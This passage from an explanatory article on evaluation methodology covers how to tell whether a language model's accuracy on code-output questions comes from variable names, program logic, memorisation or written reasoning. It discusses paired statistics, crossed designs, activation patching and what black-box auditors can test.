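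The overlap can be much larger than in this example. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, had five language models predict numbers in 20 scientific datasets after seeing five examples from each. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Naming the quantity to be predicted raised the median $R^2$ by 0.063 when the input columns had no names but by only 0.009 when they did, so the gain credited to that name is seven times larger if it is counted before the column names rather than after.

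They also shuffled the column names, so that the same words described the wrong numbers. The improvement due to names fell from 0.343 to 0.046, which suggests that relevant vocabulary alone helped little. An experimenter could shuffle the names within a program in the same way, though some of them would mislead the model.

Besides logic, the function bodies contain library calls, error messages and familiar patterns that might help the model recall the program. The 13 to 17 points are therefore an estimate of what the bodies contribute as a whole, and the logic's share is still unknown.

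### Comparing the same questions

When the full original code replaces unrelated code, the model gets 108 questions right that it had got wrong and 20 wrong that it had got right. The results for the other 272 don't change. The net gain is 88 questions, or 22 percentage points.

If the choice of program made no difference, each of the 128 changed answers would be equally likely to improve or worsen. A split as uneven as 108 to 20 would occur less than once in a trillion experiments. This calculation is McNemar's test, which ignores the unchanged questions because both prompts did equally well on them.

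Using the same questions also makes the estimate more precise. With $b$ improvements, $c$ deteriorations and $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} \approx 2.6 \text{ points,}$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 27 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions would give a standard error of 3.3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why pairing helps: a question that is easy in one condition tends to be easy in the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

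A gain of 22 points would be clear even in an unpaired comparison, but the 5 points that the names add to the full code would not, because the standard error of that difference is 3.2 points. If restoring the names corrects 36 answers and makes 16 wrong, the paired standard error is 1.8 points, and McNemar's test gives $p \approx 0.008$.

Even that result depends on how many comparisons the experimenter makes. Five prompts allow ten pairwise comparisons, and a simple correction then requires $p$ to be below 0.05/10 = 0.005, so the 5-point difference is not significant. It would be significant if the experimenter had chosen only four comparisons in advance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) offers a single statistical model for such comparisons that keeps the pairing when there are more than two sets of scores.

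The calculations above also assume that the 400 questions are independent. If they consist of 100 programs with four inputs each, one misread program can produce four wrong answers. Miller found that accounting for such grouping about tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Some answers also change at random between runs. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this variation usually exceeds the variation from the choice of questions once the comparison is paired. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the smallest difference a researcher can detect between two typical models is about 8 points with pairing alone, and 2 to 4 points if repeated answers are also averaged. The experimenter should therefore ask every question several times. Otherwise, some of the 108 improvements are probably luck, and studying those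 individually would waste effort.

### Forbidding written reasoning

Next, the experimenter makes the model answer immediately. It gets 50% right with unrelated code and 64% with the full original code, so 14 points of the earlier 22-point gain remain. If the model wrote nothing before answering, most of the gain doesn't need written reasoning.

Subtracting 14 from 22 can't establish that the written reasoning produced the other 8 points. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) distinguishes an effect measured with the intermediate step held fixed from the effect that normally passes through that step. Forbidding reasoning measures the first, because it fixes the intermediate step at "nothing written". When the model is free to write, it might take all its answers from its written reasoning, including those it could have reached without writing. The written reasoning would then produce all 22 points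 of the gain, even though 14 remain when it is forbidden.

The 8-point difference is also imprecise because it compares two gains, each with its own error. If each gain has a standard error of 2.6 points and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 3.7 points and a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 15 points.

Swapping the reasoning between prompts measures the two routes more directly. The experimenter can attach reasoning written with the real program to the prompt with unrelated code, or do the reverse. Zaman and Srivastava made both swaps in their hint experiments. The hint's direct effect was larger than the effect carried by the reasoning on two of the three datasets for Gemma 3 4B, but smaller on two of the three for Llama 3 8B. With code, the relative size of the two effects may also vary by model and dataset.

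As with edited traces, the model could copy an answer stated in the swapped reasoning. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) cut each piece of reasoning at every fourth sentence, moved the part before the cut to a prompt without the misleading cue, and sampled 30 answers. This method could help with code if the experimenter used only cuts that come before the final value appears.

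The 14 points gained without written reasoning could still come from names. To check, the experimenter has to run the names-only and neutral-name prompts without written reasoning too. The result is a crossed design, which tests every combination of three factors: whether the prompt has informative names, whether it includes function bodies, and whether the model writes out its reasoning. Comparing the eight conditions shows whether the code's logic still helps when the model has to answer immediately.

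### Results that would overturn each explanation

A behaviour-changing edit, such as switching even to odd in `total`, separates the effect of the program's logic from that of everything else in the function bodies. In this test, the one-sentence description must not reveal the new answer, and the model should have to answer immediately in half of the runs.

| Explanation | Result that would overturn it |
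|---|---|
| Length or code format | Unrelated code of equal length gives little of the gain |
| Names | After an edit, answers move to the new correct values while the names stay the same |
| Memory of the program | The gain is just as large on new programs of similar difficulty |
| The program's logic | After an edit, answers stay at the old values or move to those the names suggest |
| Logic followed without writing | Answers reach the new values only when the model can write first |

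The invented results already count against length and format as explanations for the gain. Names can't explain all of it either, since 17 of the 22 points remain when the names are neutral, but the edits would show whether names still determine particular answers. The memory test has to use several kinds of program, because a model can know an algorithm well without having seen the exact code.

Patching activations from a run on the edited program into a run on the original would add evidence about where the model stores the result of the program's logic. If the model answers immediately and these patches move its answer to the predicted value more often than control patches do, that supports silent use of the program. A failed patch shouldn't overturn a clear result from the edits.

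### A real study with two baselines

*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues, October 2026) used a crossed design to test written reasoning in a related task, writing code to answer questions about databases. The study combined 304 questions, each phrased in three ways, with two programming languages (SQL and Python), eight reasoning conditions and six model configurations, which gave 87,552 results.

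In the direct condition, the model wrote no visible reasoning. In four others, it reasoned in eight steps, using English, SQL, Python or pseudocode. The three controls supplied the model with filler about everyday tasks, a scrambled set of reasoning-like steps, or reasoning for a different question. Leelar and colleagues compared each control with both the direct condition and coherent English reasoning. These are the differences in percentage points for the original phrasing:

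| Text supplied | Against no visible reasoning | Against coherent English reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | +0.90 | −0.36 |
| Scrambled steps | +1.43 | +0.16 |
| Reasoning for another question | +0.77 | −0.49 |

Only the 1.43-point advantage of scrambled steps remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The effect was larger for SQL questions in non-technical language. Scrambled steps raised accuracy on these from 27.5% to 32.6%, while coherent English reasoning reached 28.8%.

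The figures imply that coherent reasoning beat the direct condition by only about 1.3 points, so there was hardly any benefit for its content to explain. Without the direct condition as a second baseline, the fact that the controls did about as well as coherent reasoning could be mistaken for evidence that the content of reasoning doesn't matter.

The main analysis compared each of the seven other conditions with the direct one, separately for every model configuration, phrasing and programming language. None of the 252 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. As Leelar and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show the conditions are equivalent. If 15% of the answers change in a comparison on 304 questions, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 3 points.

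Scrambled steps may have succeeded for at least two ordinary reasons. The researchers made the steps from a template about the current question, so the steps could have included useful words. The models also wrote their own reasoning after all three kinds of control text, averaging 8.6 to 10.2 steps. Because the controls added text to this reasoning instead of replacing it, they can't show whether its words matter.

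Two of the models also had a setting for internal reasoning, and the researchers couldn't see that reasoning. Turning it on or raising its budget produced 16 reliable differences in 96 comparisons. Fifteen were improvements for Gemma 4, and the other was a drop of 7.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A test that varies only the visible text can miss such effects.

### Separating text, activations and computation

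*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, April 2026) proposes testing three possible sources of a reasoning gain together: the content of the visible text, the model's activations, and additional computation of any kind. The six recommended conditions are an unmodified baseline, a targeted change to the visible reasoning, a targeted change to the activations, a matched control for each of those changes, and extra computation alone. Researchers should also decide in advance which results would count for and against each explanation. For example, if extra computation alone recovers most of the gain, they shouldn't attribute the gain to the content of the text.

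Wang also compared methods based on each source, giving each the same amount of computation, on three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Methods that worked on activations did best on school maths, by 1.9 points. Methods based on visible text did best by 2.3 points on factual questions where the model had to follow a written search plan, and extra computation did best by 3.4 points on competition maths. No approach was consistently best on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, where the gap was 0.6 points, or about one of the 164 problems.

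Such a comparison shows which kind of help raises accuracy most, which may not be what the model ordinarily relies on. Steering activations could help a model that normally takes its answers from the text it writes. Wang addresses this with further interventions. On school maths, removing selected activations lowered accuracy by 8.6 points more than a matched sham intervention did. There are no such results for HumanEval+, so the evidence for treating activations as the default explanation is weakest for programming.

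### What outsiders can test

Most outside evaluators have what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, which means they can send prompts and read outputs but can't inspect weights or activations. That is enough to run the five prompts in the invented investigation, compute the paired statistics and test the edits to the program. Probes and patching need the weights, or at least a provider that will run those tests for the evaluator.

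Tests of written reasoning can be run without the weights, but they need settings that a provider may not offer. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users can't turn off the model's thinking, so an outsider can't measure the silent gain on it. An outsider can't edit the reasoning either. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company never returns the raw chain of thought, and where it hides the text entirely, it ignores any text that a user puts in its place. Users can turn thinking off on Claude Opus 5, except at its two highest effort settings.

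Opus 5.5 may skip thinking on simple requests and return a response with no thinking block. If an experimenter collected these responses, most would be answers to easy questions, so a high score on them would be weak evidence that the model can silently run a harder program.

Access to the weights can also reveal influences that prompts miss. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that changing activations often exposed substantial bias in a model's predictions where tests of inputs and outputs had found little. Similarly, a model might follow a loop correctly in its activations but give an answer determined by a misleading function name. Its outputs alone could make it look as if it had never followed the loop.
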